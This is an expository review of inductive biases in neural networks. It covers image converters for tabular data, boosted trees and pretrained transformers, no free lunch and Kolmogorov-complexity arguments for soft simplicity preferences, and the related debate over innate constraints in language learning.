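Finzi and colleagues had already made the missing comparison with a dense network when they tested residual pathway priors, which let a layer depart from a convolution but penalize the departure. They compared a dense network, a dense network with a prior that favours convolution, and an ordinary convolutional network. They used photographs from CIFAR-10 and tables from four UCI regression tasks, reshaping the tables into images and padding them with zeros. The networks had nine convolutional layers or their dense equivalent for photographs, and three for tables.

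The table gives the percentage of test images misclassified for CIFAR-10 and the mean squared error for the other datasets, so lower is better. The figure after ± is one standard deviation over ten trials.

| Data | Dense | Soft convolution | Hard convolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 37.61 ± 0.56 | 12.62 ± 0.34 | 12.03 ± 0.46 |
| Energy | 0.39 ± 0.48 | 0.73 ± 0.44 | 1.34 ± 0.38 |
| Fertility | 0.049 ± 0.0044 | 0.060 ± 0.0097 | 0.076 ± 0.0157 |
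| Pendulum | 4.65 ± 0.50 | 4.25 ± 0.50 | 4.63 ± 0.36 |
| Wine | 0.66 ± 0.058 | 0.69 ± 0.031 | 0.79 ± 0.092 |

On photographs, convolution removed two-thirds of the dense network's errors, and the soft version kept nearly all of that gain. On tables, convolution's hard constraint raised the error to 3.4 times the dense network's on Energy, 1.6 times on Fertility and 1.2 times on Wine, while the two networks had about the same error on Pendulum. Each average is over ten trials, so its standard error is about a third of the standard deviation shown, and chance is unlikely to explain the three gaps.

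The soft network avoided between 59% and 77% of the harm on those three tables. Finzi and colleagues conclude that it performs about as well as whichever model suits the data. That is fair for Wine and Pendulum, but on Fertility its error was 22% higher than the dense network's. On Energy its error was nearly double, though that gap is smaller than the spread between trials.

Four small regressions are little evidence about tables in general, but their results are consistent with the bound experiment. A convolutional network can learn from a table despite its assumptions, but it usually does worse than a network without them.

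### Moving related columns together

Because the order of the columns is arbitrary, a designer can choose a better one. The search for an order with low correlation between blocks, which partly repaired shuffled speech, rearranged the inputs along one axis. Several methods arrange the columns in two dimensions and feed the result to an image network.

The best known is DeepInsight, by Sharma, Vans and colleagues (2019), in *DeepInsight*. It works in four steps:

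1. Treat each column as a point, whose coordinates are that column's values in all the training rows.
2. Map these points to a plane with an algorithm such as t-SNE, which puts points with similar coordinates close together.
3. Find the smallest rectangle that contains all the points, rotate it upright and divide it into pixels.
4. For each row of the table, draw an image by writing every column's value at that column's pixel.

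The layout is the same for every row, and only the brightness changes. Columns that land on the same pixel are averaged, which is unavoidable in large tables. One test set had 60,483 gene measurements to fit into a 200 by 200 image, which has 40,000 pixels.

Sharma and colleagues report higher accuracy than a random forest (an average over many decision trees) on all five of their data sets: 99% against 96% for telling ten cancers apart by gene activity, 97% against 90% for spoken vowels, 92% against 90% for newsgroup texts, and 98% against 94% and 88% against 62% for two artificial sets. The test sets were small. The newsgroup test set was a tenth of the 1,427 texts, or about 143, so the two-point lead there amounts to about three documents. They compared their method only with a single decision tree, a random forest and AdaBoost, an early boosting method, so the results do not show whether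 a dense network would have done as well.

*Converting tabular data into images for deep learning with convolutional neural networks* (Zhu, Brettin and colleagues, 2021) introduces IGTD, which gives every column its own pixel and leaves no pixel blank. IGTD ranks all pairs of columns from most to least similar and all pairs of pixels from nearest to farthest, then swaps columns between pixels until the two rankings agree as well as possible.

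For example, in a strip of three pixels, the pairs (1, 2), (2, 3) and (1, 3) rank 1, 2 and 3 by distance, with the tie between the first two broken arbitrarily. Suppose columns A and C are the most alike (rank 1), then B and C (rank 2), then A and B (rank 3). In the order A, B, C, the two rankings differ by 2, 0 and 2, a total of 4. Swapping B and C reduces the total to 0, so the algorithm keeps the swap.

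Each step tries one column against all the others, and each trial involves about 2N ranks in a table of N columns. A step therefore involves about 12 million ranks for the 2,500 genes that Zhu and colleagues used, and about 7 billion for the 60,483 genes in the DeepInsight test. This helps explain why the survey *Representation Learning for Tabular Data* (2025) describes such methods as struggling with very wide tables. Zhu and colleagues report that convolutional networks trained on their images predicted cancer cells' responses to drugs better than networks trained on other converters' images and models trained on the original table.

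Later work mostly changes how similarity is measured or how the image is filled. Lin and Wu (2026), in *Image generator for tabular data based on non-Euclidean metrics for CNN-based classification*, replaced IGTD's straight-line distance with alternatives such as one minus the correlation. Two genes that rise and fall together at very different levels are far apart by straight-line distance but close by the correlation measure. *LM-IGTD* (2024) adapts the method to tables with few columns by generating extra noisy columns. DeepMapper, from *Novel applications of Convolutional Neural Networks in the age of Transformers*, instead gives each column one pixel without arranging the columns, on the grounds that arranging takes computation and that averaging overlapping columns can destroy information.

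Arranging columns can make related columns neighbours, but it does little to justify weight sharing. Even if the method puts height beside weight and income beside spending, a detector that subtracts neighbours still computes unrelated quantities for the two pairs, as in the customer table.

### Tests by people who did not invent the method

Medeiros Neto, da Silva Neto and Endo (2023), in *A comparative analysis of converters of tabular data into image*, tested three converters that others had invented, DeepInsight, IGTD and a similar method called REFINED. For each of two tasks, they used the records of 11,448 patients, with 27 columns of symptoms and personal details. One task was to tell mosquito-borne infections from inconclusive cases, and the other was to tell dengue from chikungunya. They trained a network with a single convolutional layer on each converter's images and compared it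 with XGBoost, which used the original columns. XGBoost is a popular program for boosted trees, which adds decision trees one at a time so that each corrects the errors of those before it.

DeepInsight was the best of the converters, and its network came within about one percentage point of XGBoost on both tasks. The researchers then searched 1,000 configurations for a better network. The best ones had two or three convolutional layers and several dense ones, and they trailed XGBoost by about 2 points on the first task and 2.4 on the second, averaged over the quality measures. Extra depth could add little because the images were only 7 by 7 pixels.

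Some comparisons leave out tree models but test whether the arrangement of columns matters. In *VG-TIE*, Chushig-Muzo, López-Ramos and colleagues (2026) trained the same small convolutional network on images from different converters, including a bar chart with one bar per column, in which related columns are not deliberately placed together. The scores below are AUCs, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.

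| Table | Columns | Bar chart | DeepInsight | IGTD | VG-TIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Parkinson's disease | 22 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Biodegradable chemicals | 41 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Spam | 57 | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Musk molecules | 168 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.94 |

The bar chart beat DeepInsight and IGTD on every table, but these numbers probably understate both methods. Some scores were below 0.5, which suggests that training failed, and DeepInsight's AUC on the spam table had a standard deviation of 0.22 across five data splits. All images were 64 by 64 pixels, so DeepInsight scattered a few dozen columns over 4,096 pixels, mostly too far apart to fall within the same convolution window. Chushig-Muzo and colleagues were also promoting their own converter, VG-TIE,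 which draws lines between columns according to their values.

The ranking changes with a stronger network. In *Test-Time Augmentation for Tabular-to-Image Classifiers under Distribution Shifts*, Loza, Grijalva and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet photographs. DeepInsight and IGTD were among the steadiest of six converters on a table of home loans and another of voters. Whichever converter the researchers used, most AUCs were between 0.60 and 0.75 on the loans and between 0.80 and 0.90 on the voters, so the arrangement of the columns seems to have mattered less than the table.

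Results also depend on who runs the test. DeepInsight's inventors reported that it beat random forests by nine points on average, but *Table2Image* (2024), which introduces a rival method, reports 80.3% accuracy for DeepInsight on six tables and 88.8% for its own method. A fair test of the idea would apply the earlier shuffle test to the arranged columns.

### Boosted trees and pretrained transformers

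Neural networks of any kind work less well on tables than on images or text. In *An Inductive Bias for Tabular Deep Learning*, Beyazit, Kozaczuk and colleagues (2023) note that neural networks typically do worse on tables than tree-based methods, and attribute this to the irregular functions needed to fit tables. A decision tree splits on one column at a time ("is income above 30,000?"), so it doesn't need the columns to be in a particular order or on a common scale.

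Boosted trees were still a strong default in 2025. *Summarize-Exemplify-Reflect* (2025) reports that XGBoost was the best method on six of nine tables when trained on all the training data. On the other three, a method that prompts a language model with lessons drawn from the table did better. Zhu and colleagues reported a win for IGTD on predicting drug response in cancer cells. On the same task, *UNNT* reports that XGBoost predicted better than a convolutional network and ran faster on the same graphics processor, though it needed more memory.

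The main challenger to boosted trees is a transformer pretrained on tables. TabPFN learns from a huge number of artificial tables, then takes the training rows of a new table as input and predicts the remaining labels without further training. Its first version suited only small tables and could not run on the nine full tables in the XGBoost comparison. A second version, which Hollmann and others published in *Nature* in January 2025, beat tuned boosted trees on tables of up to 10,000 rows. Later that year, Erickson and others released TabArena, a regularly updated benchmark. They found that boosted trees remained strong, that other neural networks had caught up when given long tuning and combined into ensembles, and that pretrained models did best on small tables. None of these leading methods relies on convolution over columns, and TabPFN gives no special role to adjacent columns.

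Tables differ so much that results from a few can mislead, which is why *A Closer Look at Deep Learning Methods on Tabular Datasets* (2024) covers 32 methods on more than 300 tables. There is much less evidence on convolution. With arranged columns and a well-chosen converter, it trailed XGBoost by one to two and a half points on the patient records. With columns in arbitrary order, its error ranged from level with a dense network's to more than three times as high. The two 2026 studies of converters report no accuracy for trees. Chushig-Muzo and colleagues did train XGBoost on two of their tables, but only to see which columns it relied on.

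## The case for one flexible learner with soft preferences

Convolution suits photographs, boosted trees and pretrained transformers suit tables, and built-in rotations suit molecules. Results like these seem to support the usual advice to match the network to the problem. Goldblum and colleagues and Wilson disagree with that advice. They argue that one learner could handle most problems if it could represent almost any function but preferred simple ones. Their argument has four steps:

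1. If every way of labelling the data is equally likely, no learner does better than guessing.
2. Almost all of those labellings are patternless, whereas real data have patterns that allow a short description.
3. Neural networks prefer functions with short descriptions.
4. A network with a very large hypothesis space can therefore still generalise well on many kinds of real data.

### What the no free lunch theorems average over

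David Wolpert proved the best-known no free lunch theorem for learning in 1996. It states that all learners have the same accuracy on examples outside the training set, averaged over all possible ways of labelling those examples. In the toy case from the first section, three strips were unseen and eight functions fitted the training data. Whatever labels a learner gives those three strips, one of the eight functions agrees with all three labels, three agree with two, three agree with one, and one agrees with none. The average is 1.5 out of 3, or 50%. It is also 50% for any other number of unseen examples, even if the learner always predicts the opposite of what the training data suggest.

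The theorem assumes that all labellings are equally likely. Goldblum and colleagues illustrate how odd this assumption is with a sequence of one million 1s. If all sequences are equally likely, the next symbol is as likely to be 0 as 1, though hardly anyone would bet on 0.

A textbook theorem by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David shows, without averaging, that for every learner there is at least one task on which it will probably do badly while another learner does perfectly. Goldblum and colleagues reply that this matters only if such tasks come up in practice.

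### The version based on complexity

In the sense of Kolmogorov complexity, a string is patternless if no program shorter than the string outputs it. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits but fewer than 2⁹⁰¹ programs of 900 bits or less, so the chance that a random 1,000-bit string has a program at least 100 bits shorter than itself is below 2⁻⁹⁹, or roughly 10⁻³⁰.

Real data compress better than randomly shuffled data. Goldblum and colleagues used a standard program to compress a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, but the compressed file took 837 megabytes after they shuffled the data at random. For a set of speech recordings, the compressed size was 8.36 gigabytes before shuffling and 9.69 gigabytes after.

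They then applied the counting argument to labels. Suppose *n* examples receive random labels from C classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p satisfies

CE(p) ≥ ln C − (ln 2 / n) × [K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c].

CE(p) is the cross-entropy, the average negative natural log of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. Lower is better, and a classifier that gives each of the C classes the same probability scores ln C. K(p) is the length of the classifier's description in bits, and c is a small constant.

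The proof treats the classifier as a compression method. If the classifier gives the correct label probability q, that label takes −log₂ q bits to store. Storing all n labels takes about n × CE(p) / ln 2 bits, plus the bits that describe the classifier. Random labels almost never have a description much shorter than n log₂ C bits, so the total must be about that much. A classifier with a short description must therefore have a cross-entropy close to ln C.

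For example, with a million random yes-or-no labels, a classifier with a 4,000-bit description and δ = 0.05, the bracket comes to about 4,028 bits plus c. The cross-entropy is therefore at least 0.690, compared with 0.693 for guessing.

Unlike Wolpert's theorem, this one covers labels the classifier has already seen. A network whose description is longer than the list of labels can still memorise them, so the theorem is consistent with large networks being able to fit random labels. Conversely, if a compact network predicts a long list of labels much better than guessing, the labels must have a short description.

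### How strongly networks prefer simple functions

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, measured the preference for simple functions on a small problem. Their dense networks took seven yes-or-no values and gave a yes-or-no answer, so there were 128 possible inputs and 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. They drew random weights 100 million times and recorded which function each network computed. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity, which they estimated by compressing the list of its 128 outputs.

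The preference for simple functions has to be strong because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If the probability of each function halves with every bit, the two effects cancel, and a random network is as likely to have a complexity of 20 bits as one of 10. If the probability halved only every two bits, 20 bits would be 32 times as likely as 10.

In ordinary networks the two effects nearly cancelled. Mingard and colleagues then weakened the preference by drawing the starting weights from a distribution eight times as wide. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but complex functions now had most of the total probability. After training on 64 of the 128 inputs, this network made significantly more errors on the other 64 than the ordinary network did when the target function was simple. Both networks did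 badly on very complex targets. A learner that picked at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fitted the training data did no better than chance. Averaged over all possible targets, the three learners have the same error, as Wolpert's theorem requires.

They also compared this soft preference with a hard limit by discarding every function above a chosen complexity. The error was lowest when the limit equalled the target's complexity. Raising the limit further made the random learner steadily worse but hardly affected the ordinary network. The ordinary network's soft preference thus did about as well as the best hard limit, which a designer could not have known in advance.

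The evidence from language models is more mixed. Goldblum and colleagues had versions of GPT-2 generate strings of 100 binary symbols, and measured each string's complexity by the length of the shortest piece that produces it when repeated. Random strings averaged 98.36, and strings from GPT-2 with random weights averaged 98.00. After training on text, the average was 60.81 for the smallest version and 46.34 for the largest. Untrained networks favoured repetition, and in a test with strings of ten symbols they produced the simplest strings far more often than complex ones. But on the longer strings, nearly all of the preference for simplicity came from training.

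Wilson attributes the preference mainly to the architecture. He cites work in which Chiang and others used no optimiser but drew random weights until the training error was low, and the resulting networks generalised competitively. The share-price experiment in the first section shows that optimisers can still lead to different functions with the same error.

### A degree-15 polynomial that behaves like a straight line

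Wilson uses polynomials to show how a learner can be flexible and still prefer simple answers. A polynomial of degree 15 has 16 coefficients, w₀ to w₁₅, and can bend to fit noise. The remedy is a penalty that grows with the degree:

loss = misfit + Σⱼ γʲ wⱼ², with γ > 1.

Suppose the data are the two points (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the misfit is weighted so heavily that the curve has to pass through both. The point (0, 0) forces w₀ to be 0, and the point (1, 1) makes the other 15 coefficients sum to 1. The penalty is smallest when each of these wⱼ is proportional to 1/γʲ.

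| Penalty growth γ | Coefficient of x | Height of the curve at x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal penalties) | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

A straight line through the two points has a height of 0.5 midway between them. With a steep penalty, the polynomial nearly matches that line. With γ = 2, it still falls well below the line, so a preference in the right direction must also be steep enough.

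The polynomial can still curve when a straight line doesn't fit the data. If we add a third point at (0.5, 0.25), all three points lie on y = x². With γ = 100, the coefficient of x² then rises to about 0.98 and the coefficient of x falls to about 0.01.

Wilson compared polynomials of degree 2, degree 15, and degree 15 with the penalty on data from three functions, averaging over 100 fits. The penalised polynomial matched or beat the other two for every function and every amount of data. Goldblum and colleagues ran a similar test on a cosine, x² and a polynomial of degree 10, using a penalty that grows with the square of the degree. They set the penalty's strength to 0.001 for the degree-10 target and 0.01 for the others, so they did not use exactly the same learner for every problem.

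### Combining a small and a large image network

The same authors then tried the idea on photographs. GoogLeNet is a fairly small convolutional network that does well on small collections. ViT-B/16 is a large vision transformer that does well on ImageNet. Goldblum and colleagues trained both and combined their outputs as

c × transformer output + (1 − c) × GoogLeNet output,

with a penalty λc² that favours GoogLeNet. They kept the weights of both networks fixed and trained only c. They repeated the test with Swin-B, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows. The table gives test accuracy.

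| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.84% | 75.16% | 69.78% |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.02% | 48.14% | 81.07% |
| GoogLeNet + ViT-B/16 | 93.86% | 71.99% | 81.09% |
| Swin-B | 74.71% | 64.20% | 83.58% |
| GoogLeNet + Swin-B | 93.76% | 75.36% | 83.15% |

The combinations mostly match the better of their two parts. The exception is CIFAR-100, where adding ViT-B/16 cost GoogLeNet more than three percentage points.

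This experiment supports a weaker claim than the polynomial does. The combined learner contains a convolutional network with hard constraints, and it prefers that network's answers. It also needs enough computation to train and run both networks. In effect, it learns from the data which of two specialised designs to use.

### The cost of choosing among 100 million models

A learner that can choose between two designs could perhaps choose among many more. A person who tries several networks and keeps the best is already doing this, so Goldblum and colleagues treat the person and the network as one larger learner. They ask how much this learner would overfit if it picked, from 100 million trained models, the one with the lowest error on 20,000 held-out examples.

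The bound from the section on tables applies, with ln(100 million) in place of the description length. With 99% confidence, the gap between the error on the held-out examples and the error on new data is at most

√[(ln 10⁸ + ln 100) / (2 × 20,000)] = 0.024,

or 2.4 percentage points. Goldblum and colleagues give 3.4 points, which is the result without the 2 in the denominator. The gap is small either way, and it grows slowly with the number of models. For 100 models it would be 1.5 points.

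The same reasoning may explain why years of competition on a few public benchmarks have done little harm. Recht and others collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found that the best models kept nearly the same ranking.

The gap depends much more on the number of held-out examples. With 200 instead of 20,000, it grows to 24 points, so a small project cannot search this widely without overfitting. Goldblum and colleagues also suggest searching over all models with short code, since a near state-of-the-art vision model fits in 280 characters. That is 2,240 bits at eight bits per character, which permits a gap of about 20 points with 20,000 held-out examples and 9 points with 100,000.

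The procedure also requires training every candidate, which is why Goldblum and colleagues call it impractical. A search can choose among hard constraints as easily as among soft ones, so the calculation is a good argument for automating the choice of network but gives no reason to prefer soft constraints.

### Are hard constraints unnecessary?

Wilson makes the stronger claim that restriction biases are "not only unnecessary, they are arguably undesirable", because a designer should allow any solution that could describe the data, and data may be only approximately symmetric.

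There is good evidence that hard constraints can be undesirable, since models that used them did badly on the pendulum in a light wind and on most of the tabular datasets.

The evidence that hard constraints are unnecessary is weaker. Wilson relies on residual pathway priors, which often did as well as a perfectly constrained network when the symmetry was exact. But when Kim and colleagues repeated one of those tests, the soft network did clearly worse than the hard one. Soft networks also did worse than hard ones in Wang's tests on unseen orientations.

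Another objection is that the lead of equivariant networks grew with compute on molecules. But it did not grow on rigid-body scenes, and neither study tested a soft penalty on the weights.

Wilson also cites the finding that trained vision transformers can be more equivariant to shifts than convolutional networks, but those transformers were trained on very large numbers of photographs.

A soft constraint gave a small benefit in a particle physics experiment. In *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity*, Glowacki (2026) trained a transformer to tell whether a spray of particles came from a gluon or a W boson. According to special relativity, the answer should not depend on the observer's speed, but detectors break this symmetry slightly. One version of the network was therefore penalized when its output for a spray differed from its output for the same spray as a moving observer would see it.

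The penalty made no real difference on the kinds of particle used in training, where accuracy was 94.0% with it and 94.2% without. When Glowacki replaced the W bosons with the similar Z bosons, accuracy was 78.4% with the penalty and 76.6% without, a gap no larger than the variation between runs. With top quarks, which are less similar, accuracy was 54.1% with the penalty and 52.6% without, both close to guessing. The loss of the penalised network was much less sharply curved, and a smaller network learned to imitate it more easily. Both are signs that the penalty produced a simpler function, but it improved accuracy only slightly.

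Soft preferences can also require more computation. The residual pathway prior, for example, slowed the training of robots. Some soft methods, such as the cut-off of Rahman and colleagues, avoid most of the extra computation.

### Tasks where the simplicity bias hurts

Step 3 of the argument assumes that neural networks prefer the kind of simplicity that real data have. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for exceptions in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*. Earlier work had traced much of the simplicity bias to ReLU, so they replaced it with a learned non-linear function, defined by about 50 points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a dense network from random weights with this function, and an outer loop moved the points to reduce the error on held-out examples.

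They measured a network's complexity by how much its output rises and falls along a straight line between two training examples. The results differed by task:

- **Photographs.** The learned functions barely improved classification. When the search started from ReLU, it ended close to GeLU, a smooth version of ReLU that was already in wide use.
- **Tables.** On 16 data sets, ordinary dense networks generally did worse than decision trees. Learned functions closed the gap. Giving each column its own learned function sometimes beat the trees, and the network then had sharp boundaries along single columns, as trees do.
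- **Predicting a number.** When the network had to output the digit in a picture as a quantity instead of choosing among ten classes, learned functions clearly helped, and the better networks were more complex.
- **Misleading cues.** The training pictures each joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, and both halves indicated the label. A ReLU network used only the digit, and was at chance when only the photograph was informative. A different learned function shifted it towards the photograph.
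- **Arithmetic.** On addition modulo 27, in which the count returns to 0 after 26, the learned functions made training about ten times faster. A single function learned for 22 such tasks together reached 61.5% accuracy on average, against 19.9% for ReLU.

Teney and colleagues accept that the simplicity bias works well on average and object only to treating it as the best choice for every task, so they do not reject the argument for a general learner. They also automated the search for a better function, which fits the idea that learners can find their own biases.

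ReLU networks seem to prefer smooth functions. These often have short descriptions, but some functions with short descriptions are not smooth. Addition modulo 27, from the arithmetic tasks, takes one line of code, so its Kolmogorov complexity is very low. But its output drops from 26 to 0 when the sum passes 26, which makes it complex by the measure of Teney and colleagues. A rule such as "income above 30,000" is also short but has a sharp jump. Even if real data have short descriptions, then, today's networks may not prefer the right functions.

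### Simple in which language?

The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language. A language with a built-in convolution command can describe a convolutional network in fewer bits than a language without one. Wilson replies that, by the invariance theorem, the shortest programs in two languages differ in length by at most the length of a program that translates one language into the other. Such a translator typically takes kilobytes at most, which is negligible compared with terabytes of data.

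The reply is less convincing for small data sets. A generalisation bound compares the length of the network's description with the number of labelled examples, however large each example is. Sixty thousand yes-or-no labels take up only 7.5 kilobytes. If changing the description language added one kilobyte to the 4,000-bit network in the section on tables, the bound on the gap between training error and error on new data would grow from 15 to 26 percentage points, so at that scale the choice of language is itself an inductive bias.

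Wilson avoids most of this penalty by taking the architecture as given and counting only the bits that training adds. The bound stays valid because the designer chooses the architecture before seeing the data. But the architecture can then encode the designer's knowledge of the problem without adding to the measured complexity.

### Short programs that take a long time to run

A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each input of a given length, however hard the problem is. Some short programs need much more computation, such as one that takes its input and, a million times in a row, squares it, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed large number. A network with a few dozen layers cannot carry out a million steps in order, so it has to memorise answers or find a shortcut.

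Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They cite work in which transformers failed at simple problems with nested structure, or learned shortcuts that did not work on new cases. A preference for short descriptions does not help if the network cannot run the short program.

A model can do more computation by writing out intermediate steps, since each new token requires another pass through the network. Goldblum and colleagues note that the model still cannot run arbitrary programs this way, because it can read only a limited length of text. They suggest giving transformers external memory and letting them use more computation on harder inputs.

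### What the spread of transformers shows

Wilson supports the argument with the history of machine learning. Researchers first designed features by hand, then built a different kind of network for each field, and then moved to "transformers for everything". The trend had gone further by late 2026, when general-purpose models led on the ARC puzzles, AlphaFold 3 had dropped its predecessor's built-in rotation symmetry, and pretrained transformers did best on small tabular datasets. This convergence would be surprising if every problem needed its own kind of learner.

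Transformers share weights across positions as strictly as convolutions do, so they do have a hard constraint, contrary to what Goldblum and colleagues suggest. The spread of transformers therefore shows that one broad hard constraint can succeed when combined with a flexible choice of which positions to connect.

Much of the success of flexible models also comes from data. ViT-B/16 reached only 72% accuracy when trained on the 50,000 photographs in CIFAR-10's training set, while GoogLeNet reached 94%, so ViT's simplicity bias did not make up for its lack of suitable assumptions about images. Vision transformers overtook convolutional networks only after pretraining on a far larger collection. GPT-2 learned most of its preference for repetitive strings from its training text.

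Wilson thinks pretraining is part of the explanation. On this view, a transformer learns general principles from its training data, such as Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Gruver and others found that a language model trained on text could forecast time series about as well as models built for forecasting, without any training on time series. If so, pretraining is another way to give a flexible network a soft preference.

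This version of the argument is more plausible, but it applies only where suitable data exist. Otherwise someone has to create them. TabPFN, for example, learned from artificial tables that reflect its designers' assumptions about what tables look like. Large models also still benefit from specialised parts, such as the convolutions in AlphaGenome and the Canon layers in language models.

### Soft constraints in language learning

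Linguists are having a similar argument about how children learn syntax. Noam Chomsky argued in 1965 that children hear too little language to learn syntax from examples alone, so they must be born with constraints on which grammars they consider. He called these constraints Universal Grammar, and they act as a hard constraint on the hypothesis space. Language models have no such rules built in, and *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) notes that they might prove that syntax can be learned without hard constraints.

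Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, think that learners need biases and that some may be innate. But they argue that the success of language models counts against the view that these biases must be categorical and specific to language. They suggest that a collection of soft constraints from many sources may be enough.

In *You can't be neutral on a moving train*, Heinz and Rawski question the distinction between soft and hard constraints. As Futrell and Mahowald summarise the objection, every learner has a hard constraint because it can consider only a fixed class of computable functions. Futrell and Mahowald reply that this is true but trivial. They say researchers were surprised that the limits of a large network's hypothesis space mattered less than the preferences within it, and they cite Wilson for the explanation.

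*Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) argued that language models are constrained, and that no unconstrained learner could learn a language from the amount of data a child receives. The no free lunch theorems lead to the same conclusion. Both sides therefore agree that a learner needs a bias but disagree about its form.

One way to study that form is to train models on "impossible" languages, which break rules that all human languages seem to follow, for instance by reversing part of every sentence. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), a commentary by Bowers and Mitchell, argues that models often learn such languages as easily as real ones and so lack human-like biases. Futrell and Mahowald reply that every impossible variant was harder for models to learn than English in the best-known experiments, which they ran with Kallini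 and others. They add that people in a 2003 study learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. A soft bias would make impossible languages harder to learn but not unlearnable, so how quickly a model learns them is better evidence of such a bias than whether it learns them.

A soft preference can also favour the formal structures that Chomsky's followers describe. *Not-So-Strange Love* (2026), a commentary by McCoy, proposes giving a network this preference through meta-learning, which trains it on many learning problems so that it learns new languages more easily.

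All of these comparisons are difficult because large models are trained on far more data than a person encounters. *A promise of LLMs*, another commentary, estimates 30 trillion words for large models and roughly 100 million for a person, a ratio of 300,000 to one. Biases matter most when data are scarce, so a model trained on trillions of words is weak evidence about which biases a child needs.

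Experiments with small training sets are more informative. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker moves the second "is" to the front, but a learner that goes by word order alone would move the first. Futrell and Mahowald describe a 2018 study in which recurrent networks learned the word-order rule. In 2025, Ahuja and others trained language models on the same data with a more realistic training objective, and the models learned the correct rule, which depends on sentence structure.
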